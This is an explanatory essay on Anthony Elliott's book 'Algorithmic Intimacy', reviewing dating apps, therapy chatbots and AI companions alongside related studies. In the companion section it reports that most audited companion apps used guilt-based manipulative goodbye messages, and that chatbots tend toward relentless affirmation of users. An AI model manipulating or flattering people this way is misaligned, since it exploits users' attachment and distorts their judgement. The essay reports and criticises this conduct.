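# Anthony Elliott's "Algorithmic Intimacy": how algorithms enter love, therapy and friendship

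## The book and its idea of algorithmic intimacy

Anthony Elliott's *Algorithmic Intimacy: The Digital Revolution in Personal Relationships* (2022) is a work of social theory about what happens to love, friendship and self-understanding when computer programs help to arrange them. Polity, a British academic publisher, published it on 27 October 2022, and the American edition followed in January 2023, according to a Polity flyer, which is why many reviewers give the later year. Elliott covers dating apps, apps that measure people's sex lives, apps and chatbots that offer psychological support, and social media and chatbots that arrange or imitate friendship. In his view, the danger to intimate life comes less from the technology than from the settled ways of living that people build around it.

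Elliott is an Australian sociologist who took his doctorate at Cambridge under Anthony Giddens, one of the best-known theorists of modern identity. He worked at the University of South Australia when the book came out. That university has since merged into Adelaide University, where he is Bradley Distinguished Professor of Sociology and directs a research centre on digital transformations, according to his staff page (Adelaide University, *Anthony Elliott*). Much of his earlier writing is about identity, globalisation and psychoanalysis.

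*Algorithmic Intimacy* completes what Elliott calls a trilogy. Dariusz Brzeziński outlines the sequence in *Making Sense of AI and Algorithmic Intimacy*, a review of the second and third volumes. *The Culture of AI* (2019) dealt with everyday conveniences such as virtual assistants, ride apps and streaming recommendations. *Making Sense of AI*, which went on sale in Britain in October 2021, covered institutions and the effects of automation on work, inequality and surveillance. The third volume turns to private life. Elliott then wrote *Algorithms of Anxiety* (2024), on fear in the digital age, and discussed all four books in an interview for the American Philosophical Association blog's *Recently Published Book Spotlight*. There he explains "algorithmic modernity", the phrase that connects them, as the present phase of modern society, in which calculation, prediction and the turning of conduct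 into data are "raised to the second power". In the newest book, he takes up a question the trilogy left him with, whether people who hand so many decisions to machines can still decide for themselves. He was still working on that question in September 2026, during a writing residency listed on the Paris Institute for Advanced Study's *Anthony Elliott* page.

### From prediction to intimacy

A predictive algorithm is a program that uses data on past behaviour to estimate what a person will want or do next. In a simplified dating app, for example, a woman accepts thirty profiles and rejects two hundred. The program finds other users whose choices resemble hers. It then calculates the chance that she will accept each profile she has not seen, and shows her the most likely ones first. It adds her reactions to her record and calculates again.

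The procedure needs only a regularity in the data, not an explanation of why she liked anyone. It also affects its own results, because she can only accept people the app has shown her, and the app then counts her acceptances as evidence of her taste. Scholars call this the performativity of prediction, meaning that a forecast helps to bring about what it forecasts. Elliott told the Blog of the APA that he took the idea from Helga Nowotny, a pioneer of science and technology studies, and tried to refine it. In *'A dangerous proposition'*, an extract from her 2026 book *Predicted*, the sociologist Mona Sloane finds a similar "prediction logic" across the digital world, from email filters to social media.

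Elliott uses the term "algorithmic intimacy" for close bonds with other people, machines or oneself that predictive algorithms form or steer, though his wording varies. On page 8, he applies it to machine intelligence that produces "new ways of ordering personal behavior and modeling intimate relationships", a passage quoted in *Fast-food Intimacy* (Lai and Cheon, 2026). Judith Bishop's review for *Australian Book Review*, *Intimate bonds*, quotes a shorter phrase, "the artificial field of intimate bonds".

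The two wordings apply to slightly different cases. If the definition depends on computing, an app that ranks dating profiles clearly qualifies, even when a couple who meet through it go on to an ordinary marriage that involves no software. If it depends on the bond being artificial, the marriage looks doubtful and the clear case is an attachment to a chatbot. Elliott includes both kinds of case, which lets him compare matchmaking programs with companion programs, but a finding about one need not hold for the other.

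### Four features

In the first chapter Elliott lists four features of algorithmic intimacy, one of which is that technology engineers the closeness. Brzeziński takes the point to be the contrast with the ordinary expectation that closeness grows out of emotional involvement. Akimaru (秋丸) (2025), in *Anthony Elliott, Algorithmic Intimacy*, a Japanese review published at Osaka University, identifies the means as prediction, copying and repetition, which run against customary ideas of what being together involves. For example, a man might like a few of his cousin's photographs in one week. The social network moves the cousin's posts up his feed, so he sees and likes more of them. After some months the cousin seems like a close friend, though neither of them set out to become closer, and the man has stopped thinking about an old schoolmate who seldom posts.

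The man would struggle to explain how this happened, which illustrates the second feature, obscurity. Users generally do not know how the algorithms work, and according to Akimaru, Elliott holds that most of the algorithms' social power is also hidden. For example, a dating app user does not see the profiles that the program ranked too low to show her, so she cannot wonder about them. Elliott likes to compare AI to electricity, which also runs unseen behind daily life. The comparison is limited, because people do not notice a missing profile the way they notice a power cut.

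Reviewers all connect the third feature with conversation in which machines take part, but they disagree about what is wrong with it. Brzeziński argues that machine-mediated communication is reduced to solutions based on probability and is therefore superficial by nature. An example would be a phone that suggests "Sounds good!" as a reply to a friend's message because people often send that phrase, whatever the friend wrote. Akimaru describes forms of conversation that demand no politeness, as with chatbots and virtual assistants. Someone might, for instance, tell a kitchen speaker to set a ten-minute timer without saying please or thank you. Akimaru adds that algorithms come to have a restraining effect in reaction.

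Both descriptions may be faithful to the chapter, since one concerns what the machine supplies and the other the politeness its user no longer owes. The second has aged better, though. A large language model, the kind of system behind today's chatbots, also writes by predicting the next piece of text, so its talk is just as probability-based. But how a sentence is produced does not settle how much it conveys, so the step from "probable" to "superficial" needs its own argument. The point about politeness holds however good the replies are, because the user can still leave in mid-sentence and hurt nobody.

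The last feature is the multiplication of bonds. Digital communication lets a person keep up many emotional connections at once, which in Brzeziński's summary makes these connections very different from traditional relationships. On a half-hour train ride, someone can flirt with three people from a dating app, reply to a group of old friends and tell a chatbot about a bad day at work.

Yao (2024), in *Anthony Elliott, Algorithmic Intimacy*, a review for the *International Journal of Communication*, remarks that Elliott does not intend his list of features to be complete and that it draws no firm border between algorithmic intimacy and other mediated kinds. Yao does not mean this as a complaint, and the remark is fair. Keeping up many bonds at once requires messages that are easy to send, not prediction, and busy letter writers did it. Matchmakers also kept their reasons to themselves. But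 letters and telephones had no program to estimate whom a person would respond to and arrange the encounter accordingly, so the first feature is the main one that distinguishes algorithmic intimacy.

### The removal of uncertainty

Elliott's larger claim about prediction is that automated intimacy is less about "renewed dynamism between people" than about "the elimination of unpredictability, uncertainty and ambivalence" (p. 11, quoted in Yao).

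Unpredictability, uncertainty and ambivalence are different things. A person is unpredictable when she does what nobody expected. A lover is uncertain when he does not know how the other person feels about him. Ambivalence means having opposed feelings towards the same person, as when someone loves a partner and resents them too. Software could work against each of these. A ranked list makes a wholly unexpected encounter less likely. A chatbot that replies at any hour removes the wait for an answer. An app that accepts only a swipe to the right or left makes the user turn a mixed feeling into a yes or a no.

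Some doubts are well worth losing, such as doubt about whether a stranger is safe to meet, and Elliott grants that handing decisions to machines brings practical benefits and new opportunities. But he worries about why people do it and how it affects them. He told the Blog of the APA that people turn to predictive technology to "escape the intensive demands and emotional torments of interpersonal relationships". Delegating decisions this way can also narrow their interests and constrain their desires. If a recommendation is based on a person's past choices and she follows it to avoid the trouble of deciding, she has fewer occasions to discover that she wants something else.

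Elliott puts this most sharply in a passage on page 49, which Brzeziński reproduces. He argues that people now make up their lives partly by "excluding themselves from their innermost emotions and personal lives", and so become shut out of what they most wanted to protect, themselves. He is thus describing a loss of self-knowledge as much as of contact with others. This emphasis probably comes from his long engagement with psychoanalysis, which treats conflicting feelings as material to work through and holds that a person who never has to face them learns little about what she wants.

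The claim is persuasive as a description of what these products promise, but research on one of them casts doubt on whether users get it. Lai and Cheon studied an AI boyfriend called "With-you" on the Chinese social app Soul. They interviewed 16 users, most of them women, aged 19 to 38, analysed the character's scripted posts, and drew on a diary that Lai kept of her own exchanges with it. The constant availability attracted people at first, much as Elliott's account would suggest. But the character forgot earlier conversations, and the platform's content rules made some topics difficult or risky to raise, so users who had hoped for emotional safety found uncertainty instead. Sixteen people on one app cannot settle the matter, but their experiences show that automation can replace uncertainty about whether a partner will answer with uncertainty about whether he will remember the user.

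### Simmel, Bauman and the longer history

In his second chapter, "Togetherness Transformed", Elliott argues against the habit of treating traditional and digital intimacy as separate worlds, and he draws on two earlier sociologists to connect them. He does not contrast algorithmic intimacy with a warmer past.

Georg Simmel, writing in Berlin around 1900, argued that city dwellers pass more strangers in a day than they could respond to with feeling, so they become reserved and deal with many of them through money and calculation. Elliott draws at length on Simmel's ideas about sociability and intimacy in a world largely governed by rationalism (pages 25 to 29 and 42 to 47, according to Yao). These ideas provide a precedent for algorithmic intimacy, since highly impersonal forms of company, and intimate relationships shaped by them, were part of urban life long before anyone wrote a matching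 program.

The second figure is Zygmunt Bauman, the Polish-British sociologist who wrote about the looseness of social ties in the late twentieth century. He catalogued the ways that people are together without necessarily being close. Pedestrians share a street for a few seconds, passengers share a carriage for an hour, and colleagues share an office under rules that limit their dealings. These forms of light, easily broken contact also predate the digitalisation of intimacy.

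From this Akimaru concludes that Elliott regards algorithmic intimacy as continuous with changes that sociologists had observed since the growth of the industrial city. Elliott recommends scepticism towards cultural pessimism like that of Sherry Turkle, an American scholar of technology who has warned for years that digital devices are weakening close relationships. If reserve, calculation and short-lived ties were common before the smartphone, the smartphone cannot be their only cause.

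This chapter is in some tension with the list of features. Brzeziński reads Elliott as saying that AI gives intimacy entirely new dimensions, while Akimaru stresses continuity. Elliott's phrase about raising prediction and measurement to the second power suggests that he might accept both views, seeing an old tendency that has grown so strong that its effects differ in kind. Even so, the precedents establish less than they seem to, since a likeness between two periods doesn't prove that one grew out of the other. There are also differences between the periods. Simmel's city dweller kept up his own reserve and could drop it for someone who interested him, whereas a dating app screens out some people before the user knows they are there to meet.

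### How Elliott makes his case

The book has six chapters. Two develop the concept of algorithmic intimacy, three apply it to what Elliott calls relationship tech, therapy tech and friendship tech, and the last sorts people's dealings with machines into conventional, cohesive and individualised forms. Elliott's aim is theoretical throughout. Bishop quotes his ambition to lay "a conceptual foundation" for a theory of algorithmic modernity, and adds that the academic style may put off readers who are not deeply invested in it.

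Elliott takes concepts from earlier thinkers, applies them to particular apps and illustrates them with accounts that users had already published. He ran no survey or experiment for the book. Yao mentions a blogger who recorded conversations with the therapy chatbot Woebot, and a user named Tim Daalderop, who posted screenshots of exchanges with a chatbot and reflected on the emotional ups and downs. Yao values these accounts because they draw attention to ordinary people's own decisions, and praises Elliott for avoiding a dystopian tone.

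This method can show that an experience is possible, since one honest blog post is enough to prove it. A good concept can also reveal similarities between products that engineers and investors classify separately, and it can give later researchers something to test, as it did for Lai and Cheon. But people who write publicly about their chatbot are unlikely to be typical users, so their accounts don't show how common an experience is. The accounts also can't separate cause from effect. If a heavy user of a companion app is lonely, the app may have caused the loneliness, or the loneliness may have led him to the app. Only a study that follows people over time or compares groups could begin to show which.

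Two reviewers criticize this weakness. Bishop quotes Elliott's statement that digital technologies are increasingly built into "our existence" and asks who "we" are, including how many Australians use these products, how old they are and what walks of life they come from. She also observes that assuming the products are everywhere suits the companies, which want them to be. Trauttmansdorff, in *Elliott Anthony (2023) Algorithmic Intimacy*, a review for *Science & Technology Studies*, recommends the book as critical social theory but finds its cases thin. Elliott writes little about the people who design, monitor and repair the software, or about its many bugs and failures, and he seldom distinguishes between groups of users. The omission of failures matters most for his central claim, because when the software broke down, the women on Soul found the uncertainty that prediction was supposed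 to remove.

The book's date also limits its evidence. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, just under five weeks after the British edition appeared, so Elliott was writing before any general-purpose chatbot was widely used. Two years later, when he described *Algorithms of Anxiety* to the Blog of the APA, he listed ChatGPT among the things people had come to fear.

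## Dating apps and therapy chatbots

Recommending people is harder than recommending films because a dating app has to find someone the user will like who will also like her. The program needs her profile and past choices, and also the past choices of the people it might show her.

### How an app ranks people

This example is invented and does not come from Elliott's book. Maya opens a dating app that can show her three men. For each man, the app estimates the chance that she will like him and the chance that he will like her back if she does. It multiplies the two to get the chance of a match.

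| | Maya likes him | He likes her back | Chance of a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Carl | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Dev | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.18 |

The app ranks people for Maya by the chance of a match, so it puts Carl first. It puts Ben last, even though he fits her taste best, because he would probably not return her like.

Sekiya, Otani and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Predictive Models into Two-Sided Recommendations*, describe a real system of this kind at CoupLink, a Japanese dating service that has had more than 1.5 million users. CoupLink also multiplies in the chance that each person logs in. Suppose that Ben opens the app on 80 per cent of days, Carl on 40 per cent and Dev on 90 per cent. Their scores become 0.06, 0.08 and 0.16, so Dev now heads the list, although he is the man Maya is least likely to like. (Her own login rate lowers all three scores equally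 and leaves the order alone.)

On CoupLink, men usually send the first like, and the method has the side effect of putting a few women who log in often and readily like people back on a great many men's lists. Sekiya and colleagues therefore give each match less weight when the woman can expect many others. If she can expect μ matches in a day, each one counts as (1 − e^(−μ))/μ of a match, which is about 0.79 for a woman who expects one match every two days and about 0.32 for a woman who expects three a day. They then limited each woman's exposure and tested the new system in the Kanto region around Tokyo, with two other regions for comparison. Likes spread more evenly, but across all users the effect on the chance of a match was too small to distinguish from zero. The effect was clearly positive once the researchers excluded the busiest 0.1 per cent of women's daily records, in which very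 large numbers of likes had led to very little conversation.

So a man's list depends partly on how many other men the app is sending to the same women. He can't see this, and might well assume the list is ranked by compatibility.

### Courtship as shopping

Elliott's chapter on relationship tech is about how choosing a partner this way affects people. In Akimaru's summary, Elliott argues that courtship gradually moved into commercial settings during the twentieth century, and that swiping completes this shift, so that people look for a partner much as they shop online. Yao notes that Elliott associates this commodified intimacy with instant gratification and disposability, among other qualities. Trauttmansdorff adds that the apps offer an ideal of a relationship that is easy to consume and spares users difficult decisions and responsibility for their choice of partner.

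Comparing dating apps to shopping captures how easily users can discard people, but it leaves out that those people can also reject them. Elliott partly allows for this when he connects online dating with his teacher Giddens's idea that modern people have to treat the self as a project and keep revising it. A dating profile is a very literal example, since its owner can change the photographs and count the results two days later.

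Elliott also writes about apps that measure sex, including Spreadsheets, an example Bishop mentions. Users left a phone on the bed, and the app used its motion sensor and microphone to report how long, how vigorously and how loudly they had sex. Couples could compare these statistics with the previous week's, but the sensors could not measure whether either partner had enjoyed it.

Elliott traces people's faith in such numbers to a wish for control over intimacy and over themselves. Akimaru and Yao both note the paradox that someone who wants to be in charge of his sex life lets a software developer define good sex. The developer chose what to count because a phone could count it. Elliott's explanation is plausible for someone who checks his figures every week and worries about them, but less so for a couple who try the app once for a laugh.

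### What users say about uncertainty

Elliott's account of dating apps can be compared with interviews by Carolina Bandinelli, who studies digital culture at the University of Warwick and has talked to users since 2017. Both appeared on *Digital intimacy* (2023), an episode of Laurie Taylor's radio programme. The episode's description highlights Bandinelli's surprising finding that sex and love are not central to how people use the apps.

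Her evidence goes against Elliott's claim that automated intimacy removes uncertainty. Bandinelli and Gandini (2022), in *Dating Apps*, drew on focus groups and interviews with 16 highly educated young adults in London. These users were unsure what to put in their own profiles, what other people's profiles meant and whether a match would lead anywhere. Stefano, who was 27, had posted a shirtless beach photograph because he thought that was what worked on Tinder. When it did not, a friend advised him to look more intellectual and, at his request, photographed him in glasses. Alexa estimated that she got one date for every 60 to 100 matches. Participants often looked up a promising match on Instagram before agreeing to meet, because the app had told them so little.

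Bandinelli and Gandini conclude that the apps promise users a rational choice but don't give them the stable information they would need to make one. They compare users to entrepreneurs investing in an unpredictable market. This seems a better comparison than Elliott's shopper, because a shopper at least knows the price.

For *Dating apps*, Bandinelli (2022) went on to interview 35 people and hold four more focus groups. Many participants thought that the apps worked badly and that there was no other way to meet anyone. They also talked about the algorithm as if it had opinions of them. Chiara, for instance, was offended by the people Hinge had matched her with and wondered what kind of person it thought she was. Bandinelli argues that they do this because modern daters are solely responsible for choosing well, and the algorithm gives them something else to blame when a choice goes wrong.

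This finding supports one part of Elliott's account. He holds that people turn to the apps to escape the strain of choosing, and blaming the algorithm does relieve some of that strain. But it doesn't make users any more certain about the other person. Users told Bandinelli that a match felt like a compliment, but that the same match might stop replying a few days later. The happiest users had protected themselves somewhat from this uncertainty by learning not to care much either way.

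Only two of her 35 interviewees were straight men, and most were middle class. Neither study includes a comparison group of people who met their partners at work or through friends. The interviews show that much uncertainty remains on the apps, but not whether there is more of it than in a bar.

### Predicting attraction between two people

The uncertainty may remain only because the predictions are still poor. If so, better software might one day remove it, and Elliott would just have been early. Psychologists have tested how accurate such predictions can be.

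In *Is Romantic Desire Predictable?* (2017), Joel, Eastwick and Finkel reported on 350 students who filled in long questionnaires about their personalities, values and preferences. A week or two later, each student went on about twelve four-minute speed dates with members of the opposite sex and rated their desire for each partner on a nine-point scale.

The researchers split every rating into parts. For example, if the average rating is 5, Ana tends to rate people one point above average, and Tom tends to receive one point above average, then we would expect Ana to give Tom a 7. If she gives him 8.5, the extra 1.5 is her particular desire for him. A matchmaking service offers to predict this last part.

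The team then used machine learning to predict each part from the questionnaires. The models explained about 5 to 18 per cent of the variation in how much people desired others in general, and 18 to 27 per cent of the variation in how desirable others found them. Particular desire was the largest of the three parts, but the best model explained about 1 per cent of it, and most did worse than guessing the average for every pair. Models could predict it moderately well from what people reported after the date, but the strongest predictor was a feeling of chemistry, which is close to desire itself.

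The participants were students of similar age who had talked for four minutes, so the study could not show whether compatibility becomes more predictable as people get to know each other. In *Predicting romantic interest during early relationship development*, Eastwick, Joel and colleagues (2023) tracked 208 single people's changing interest in 1,065 potential partners over seven months. They found only modest support for the idea that certain kinds of people suit certain other kinds. Participants were no more interested in partners who matched the ideal they had described beforehand than in those who did not.

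Companies have moved on to language models. Tinder, Bumble, Grindr and Facebook Dating are among the services adding AI matchmaking or dating assistants, according to George Washington University's *AI is Becoming the New Matchmaker* (2026). Some researchers now simulate dates by having a language model play both people. In *Love First, Know Later*, Shang, Yan and Liu (2025) tried this on records of real speed dates, using only what the daters had said about themselves beforehand. They measured how often their method ranked a couple who had matched above a couple who had not. The simulated dates scored 0.60, compared with 0.50 for guessing and 0.61 for a simple statistical formula.

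*Cognibit* (2026) cites a higher accuracy, 77.8 per cent, for a rival system on the same collection of speed dates. But that collection also contains impressions that people formed during the dates, so the result counts as a forecast only if the model used nothing but information from before the meeting.

In *Can Your AI Twin Meet People for You?*, the most careful recent test, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026) built chatbot "twins" of 710 people from questionnaires and transcripts. They let the twins talk in pairs and asked each twin how much it liked its partner. They then compared the answers with ratings from the real people, who had talked to each other on video for at least 25 minutes. The twins' answers correlated with the real ratings at 0.277, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one. A formula that used questionnaires and each person's past ratings reached 0.330.

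The simulated conversations contained some information that the formula lacked, and the signal disappeared when the researchers substituted another pair's conversation. This suggests that a little of what happens between two strangers is predictable. But the twins picked correctly which of two people had liked the other more in only 53 to 54 per cent of cases, about as good as tossing a coin. The participants were also on video calls rather than dates, and liking someone on a call is very different from desiring them.

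Dating platforms have behavioural records that none of these researchers used, and those records may well predict who will tap "like" on whom. But tapping "like" involves much less than being attracted to someone after meeting them. On present evidence, an app can make it more predictable whom people meet, as Elliott says, but what happens when two of them meet remains about as uncertain as before.

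### How Woebot worked

Users of therapy chatbots talk to software instead of another person. Elliott's main example is Woebot, an app from a company founded by the psychologist Alison Darcy. It delivered exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which teaches people to notice the thoughts that accompany low mood or anxiety and check them against the facts.

The user typed how she felt or tapped one of several suggested answers. The software classified her message and chose the next step in a conversation that the company's staff had written in advance. In an invented example, a woman writes that her manager ignored her email and must think she is useless. The chatbot asks her to write the thought in one sentence and shows her a list of common errors in thinking. She picks "mind reading". It asks what evidence she has, and she admits that the manager was travelling all day. It invites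 her to rewrite the thought, and she types that her manager may have been busy. At the end it asks about her mood again and saves the answer.

People could do this at any hour. Brian Chandler, a user who spoke on The TED AI Show (2024), found Woebot during the lockdown of 2020, when he could no longer go out to distract himself from his anxiety. He had also tried books, meditation and other apps. But the technology investor Caterina Fake, who hosts the podcast Should This Exist?, said in the episode *Woebot, the virtual therapist* that she at first thought it misguided to use technology to treat a problem that technology may have caused.

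Woebot is an odd case for a theory about predictive algorithms because people had written its replies, although its software had to estimate what each message meant. The scripted replies kept the chatbot from generating dangerous advice of its own, but a user whose problem did not fit the script got a reply written for a different problem.

### Elliott's objections to automated therapy

Elliott's best-known phrase about these products is "pathological optimism" (p. 111, quoted in Trauttmansdorff), by which he means their constant cheerfulness and readiness to affirm whatever the user says. In Yao's summary, this upbeat manner and the emphasis on immediate results do little to help people reflect on negative emotions or their past. Akimaru reports a stronger claim, that the chatbots' excessive positivity amounts to denying the idea of recovery. If every session has to end with the user in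 a better mood, there is no room for someone to recover slowly from a long bad period.

Elliott again judges the chatbots against psychoanalysis. He thinks they reverse its promise of personal freedom by turning self-knowledge into a task to manage. They also separate self-knowledge from other people. An analyst's patient learns about himself partly from how he behaves towards the analyst, whom he may resent or try to please. A Woebot user could be rude to the program, but there was no person to feel hurt or ask why he was rude.

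Much of this criticism also applies to CBT with a human therapist. CBT deliberately concentrates on present thoughts, and many people choose it because they do not want to spend years discussing their childhood. The charge that the exercise ignores negative feeling also needs qualifying, because it begins by asking for the user's worst thought. Elliott's complaint is fairer if it is about how the script moves within minutes to correcting that thought, which may be true. A woman who believes that her marriage is failing may be right, and she may need more time with that belief than an exercise allows.

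Elliott's political objection is that such tools "automate or mechanize at the level of the individual subject" what are really social problems (p. 103, quoted in Trauttmansdorff). If a nurse cannot sleep because her rent has gone up by a third, a chatbot can help her worry less about eviction at night, but it cannot lower her rent. Neither could a human therapist, but automation adds scale. Bishop quotes the boast on Woebot's website that it could form a bond "with millions of people simultaneously", and an employer might find a subscription for all its staff cheaper than hiring another nurse. Elliott's argument is strongest against that use, but it gives the nurse no reason to refuse help with her sleep.

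### What the studies found

Woebot's claim about bonds came from *Evidence of Human-Level Bonds Established with a Digital Conversational Agent* (2021), a paper by scientists at the company. They analysed 36,070 users' answers to a questionnaire that psychologists use to measure the relationship between patient and therapist. Its questions about the bond include whether patients feel that their therapist cares about them. Within days of starting, users gave Woebot scores in the range other studies had found for human therapists.

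This is evidence that people can feel attached to a script, but it is weaker evidence about therapy. The users had chosen the app, and those who disliked it had probably left before the questions appeared. The paper compared their scores with published figures from other people in other treatments, not with a control group. A high score also doesn't settle Elliott's objection, because he would expect people to like a therapist who is always available and encouraging.

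Woebot closed its app on 30 June 2025. Darcy attributed the decision largely to the cost and difficulty of meeting the US Food and Drug Administration's requirements, while large language models were changing faster than the agency's rules. By then, a randomised trial had tested a chatbot that generated its own replies.

That chatbot was Therabot, from Dartmouth College. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz, Mackin and colleagues (2025) recruited 210 adults with symptoms of depression or anxiety, or at high risk of an eating disorder. They gave 106 of them Therabot for four weeks and put the other 104 on a waiting list. Over that time, depression scores fell by an average of 6.1 points on a 27-point scale in the Therabot group and by 2.6 points in the waiting-list group. Anxiety and worries about eating and weight also improved more with the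 chatbot. Participants used it for about six hours in total and rated their relationship with it about as highly as outpatients rate theirs with human therapists.

Random assignment makes this trial much better evidence than the Woebot paper, because the two groups should have differed only in whether they had the chatbot. The widely reported 51 per cent fall in depressive symptoms needs more caution. It is the change within the Therabot group, and people on the waiting list also improved somewhat. A waiting list is also easy to outperform, because participants know whether they are getting something new or nothing. The trial did not compare Therabot with a human therapist or with a scripted program like Woebot. The team that built Therabot also ran the trial. Staff monitored the conversations so they could step in if a reply was unsafe, a safeguard an ordinary app might not provide.

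The result counts against Elliott's view but does not refute it. If the chatbots' optimism were pathological in a medical sense, users would probably get worse or stay the same, but over eight weeks of follow-up they did better than people who had no chatbot. His deeper worry was about self-understanding, which a depression questionnaire does not measure. A trial could measure it, for instance by interviewing participants a year later about what they had learned and whether they had since talked to anyone else about their troubles.

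## Friendship technology and AI companions

Friendship has no end point, whereas a person can stop using a therapy chatbot once she gets over her anxiety. Elliott's fifth chapter first covers software that helps people make friends and keep in touch, then software that takes a friend's place.

### How social media arrange friendship

Elliott starts with the rise of social media in the early 2000s. According to Akimaru, he looks at how friendship became digital and automated, how the market shaped the technology, how deeply and in what patterns people use it, and how far algorithms can form and sustain friendships. He identifies plasticity, connection and recommendation as the qualities of digital friendship.

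As an example of recommendation, suppose Nina joins a social network and adds five colleagues. Four of them are friends with Omar and one with Priya. The network suggests Omar first, because people with many friends in common often know each other. Once she adds him, it suggests more of his friends. Later it notifies her of his birthday and offers a greeting for her to send. Plasticity presumably means that she can change the connection as easily as she made it, for instance by muting him without his finding out.

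Nina might have met Omar through the same colleagues anyway, so it is hard to say how much the software contributed. The commercial motive is clearer. Bishop mentions a lawsuit in which 42 US state attorneys general accused Meta, which owns Facebook, of addicting children and teenagers through features such as notifications and endless scrolling. A company that earns money from time spent on its app earns nothing when Nina and Omar go to the pub, so it has a reason to keep friendships on the app.

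### Replika and one-sided bonds

The second half of the chapter is about chatbots such as Replika, an app that gives each user an artificial friend or partner to talk to. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) puts Replika's active users at 2.5 million and reports that about half have a romantic relationship with the chatbot. Such companions can also start conversations, for example by asking whether the user is angry with them.

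Brzeziński reports Elliott's point that some of these apps had existed for years before the pandemic isolated people and made the apps popular. The *Otago Daily Times* article *Cuddling up to the computer* describes Derek, a young American who turned to an AI companion during the pandemic, just after a break-up. He was soon talking to it for 12 hours a day.

In Trauttmansdorff's summary, such products promise company that is always available, never judges and works hard to affirm the user, and Elliott finds the psychology behind them simplistic. His criticism is understandable, because a man who has quarrelled with his sister can give Replika his side at two in the morning and get sympathy, while a friend who knows her might ask what he had said to her first.

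Elliott calls these bonds parasocial relationships, a term researchers coined in the 1950s for television viewers who felt that they knew the performers. The term only partly fits chatbots. A chatbot, as De Freitas and colleagues stress, feels nothing, while a performer has feelings but does not know that the viewer exists. The chatbot also answers the user by name, and its answers make it easier to believe that someone is there.

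Some users believe that their companion needs them. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, cite research on Replika users who felt they had to attend to the chatbot's emotions. Companies can take advantage of this by designing apps to make users feel that leaving hurts someone, even though it doesn't. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes an audit of six major companion apps, five of which used manipulative messages, including appeals to guilt, when people said goodbye.

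### What large language models changed

Older chatbots were much worse companions. Cleverbot, which dates from 2008, builds its replies from earlier users' messages. De Freitas and colleagues quote an exchange in which Cleverbot told a user that it needed them. The user answered that nobody had ever needed them, and Cleverbot replied, "If you want to."

A large language model bases each reply on the conversation so far, so it would probably have taken into account what the user had just confessed. Developers can also give it a memory. In the companion that De Freitas and colleagues built for their later experiments, the program prompted the model after every ten messages to summarise what it had learned about the user in no more than 200 words. The program added each summary to its earlier notes and supplied them all to the model in later conversations. If a woman said on Monday that she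 was dreading an interview on Thursday, the chatbot could ask on Friday how it went.

An experiment by De Freitas and colleagues weakens the claim, which Brzeziński finds in Elliott, that prediction makes machine conversation superficial. They had 1,381 people each use one of three chatbots for 15 minutes: a caring companion, a helpful assistant that showed no emotion, or a chatbot that could only convert units, do simple arithmetic and correct grammar. They found that a chatbot's competence helped explain how far loneliness fell, but feeling heard explained more. All three chatbots ran on the same model and wrote by predicting text, so prediction cannot explain why some conversations are comforting and others empty.

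Elliott could reply that people can feel heard without being heard. Ryan Boyd, a psychologist interviewed in *We interviewed AI girlfriends. Here's what they said about their partners* (Tait, 2026), says much the same when he argues that the sense of being seen is all on the human side. That is a better argument, but it concerns the relationship rather than the talk. A chatbot can discuss a bereavement at length and with tact, but it cannot miss the person who died or come to the funeral.

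Other parts of the chapter look stronger than they did in 2022. Boyd notes that chatbots have learned to speak in ways people like and tend to be positive. This is close to Elliott's complaint about relentless affirmation. The affirmation is also more convincing now that chatbots converse better, because they can agree with the details of what somebody said.

Companionship has also spread beyond companion apps. Vera, a 44-year-old woman in Massachusetts, began by asking AI to work out the calories in her dogs' food. In November 2025 she and a customised version of Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose chatbot, declared their love for each other. She told Tait that she had never set out to find a companion. Her husband works long hours, and her friends and family live in another country. Her case makes it hard to treat friendship tech as a separate kind of product, since the same program can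 be used for both everyday tasks and companionship.

### Who "we" are

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, gives the best British answer to Bishop's question about who "we" are. The institute, a government body, surveyed 2,028 people chosen to match the census. It found that 33 per cent had used AI for emotional purposes in the past year, and that 8 per cent did so weekly and 4 per cent daily.

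Young people use AI companions far more. Electronic Specifier's *Four in five young people in the UK* reports that four in five 18- to 24-year-olds have used one, based on a national survey by the Autonomy Institute. In the United States, a survey cited in *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that roughly three-quarters of teenagers have used one and more than half do so at least a few times a month.

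These figures are not directly comparable, because trying a companion app once is very different from confiding in it every night. Emotional conversations are also a small part of what people do with general-purpose chatbots. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of more than 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations in which 1.9 per cent of messages were about relationships or personal reflection.

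So "we" fairly describes young people who have at least tried these products, but most British adults had not used AI for emotional purposes in the year before the survey. Bishop asked about Australians, whom none of these surveys covered.

The small group of heavy users can be very attached. The AI Security Institute studied a Reddit forum for users of Character.AI, a service on which people talk to invented characters. During one outage, posts rose to more than 30 times their usual hourly rate. Many people described anxiety, restlessness or disturbed sleep. The posts are not evidence of how common such distress is, but the outage showed that an AI companion's constant availability depends on a company's servers.

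### Relief after a conversation

In Trauttmansdorff's reading, Elliott ends by warning that these technologies risk worsening the loneliness they are meant to cure. To test whether such technologies reduce loneliness, De Freitas and colleagues asked online workers to spend 15 minutes in one of five ways and measured their loneliness on a 100-point scale before and after.

| How they spent 15 minutes | People | Loneliness before | Loneliness after |
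|---|---|---|---|
| Talking to a chatbot | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 |
| Talking to a chatbot they believed was human | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 |
| Talking to another participant | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 |
| Watching YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 |
| Doing nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 |

Talking to the chatbot reduced loneliness by 6.8 points and talking to a human reduced it by 7.1, while the change after YouTube could have been chance. This goes against the idea that the comfort is imaginary. But the human was a stranger doing the same paid task, and the conversation lasted only a quarter of an hour, so the result doesn't show that a chatbot can match a friend. The researchers also excluded about half of their 601 recruits for failing comprehension checks, although the results held when they included everyone.

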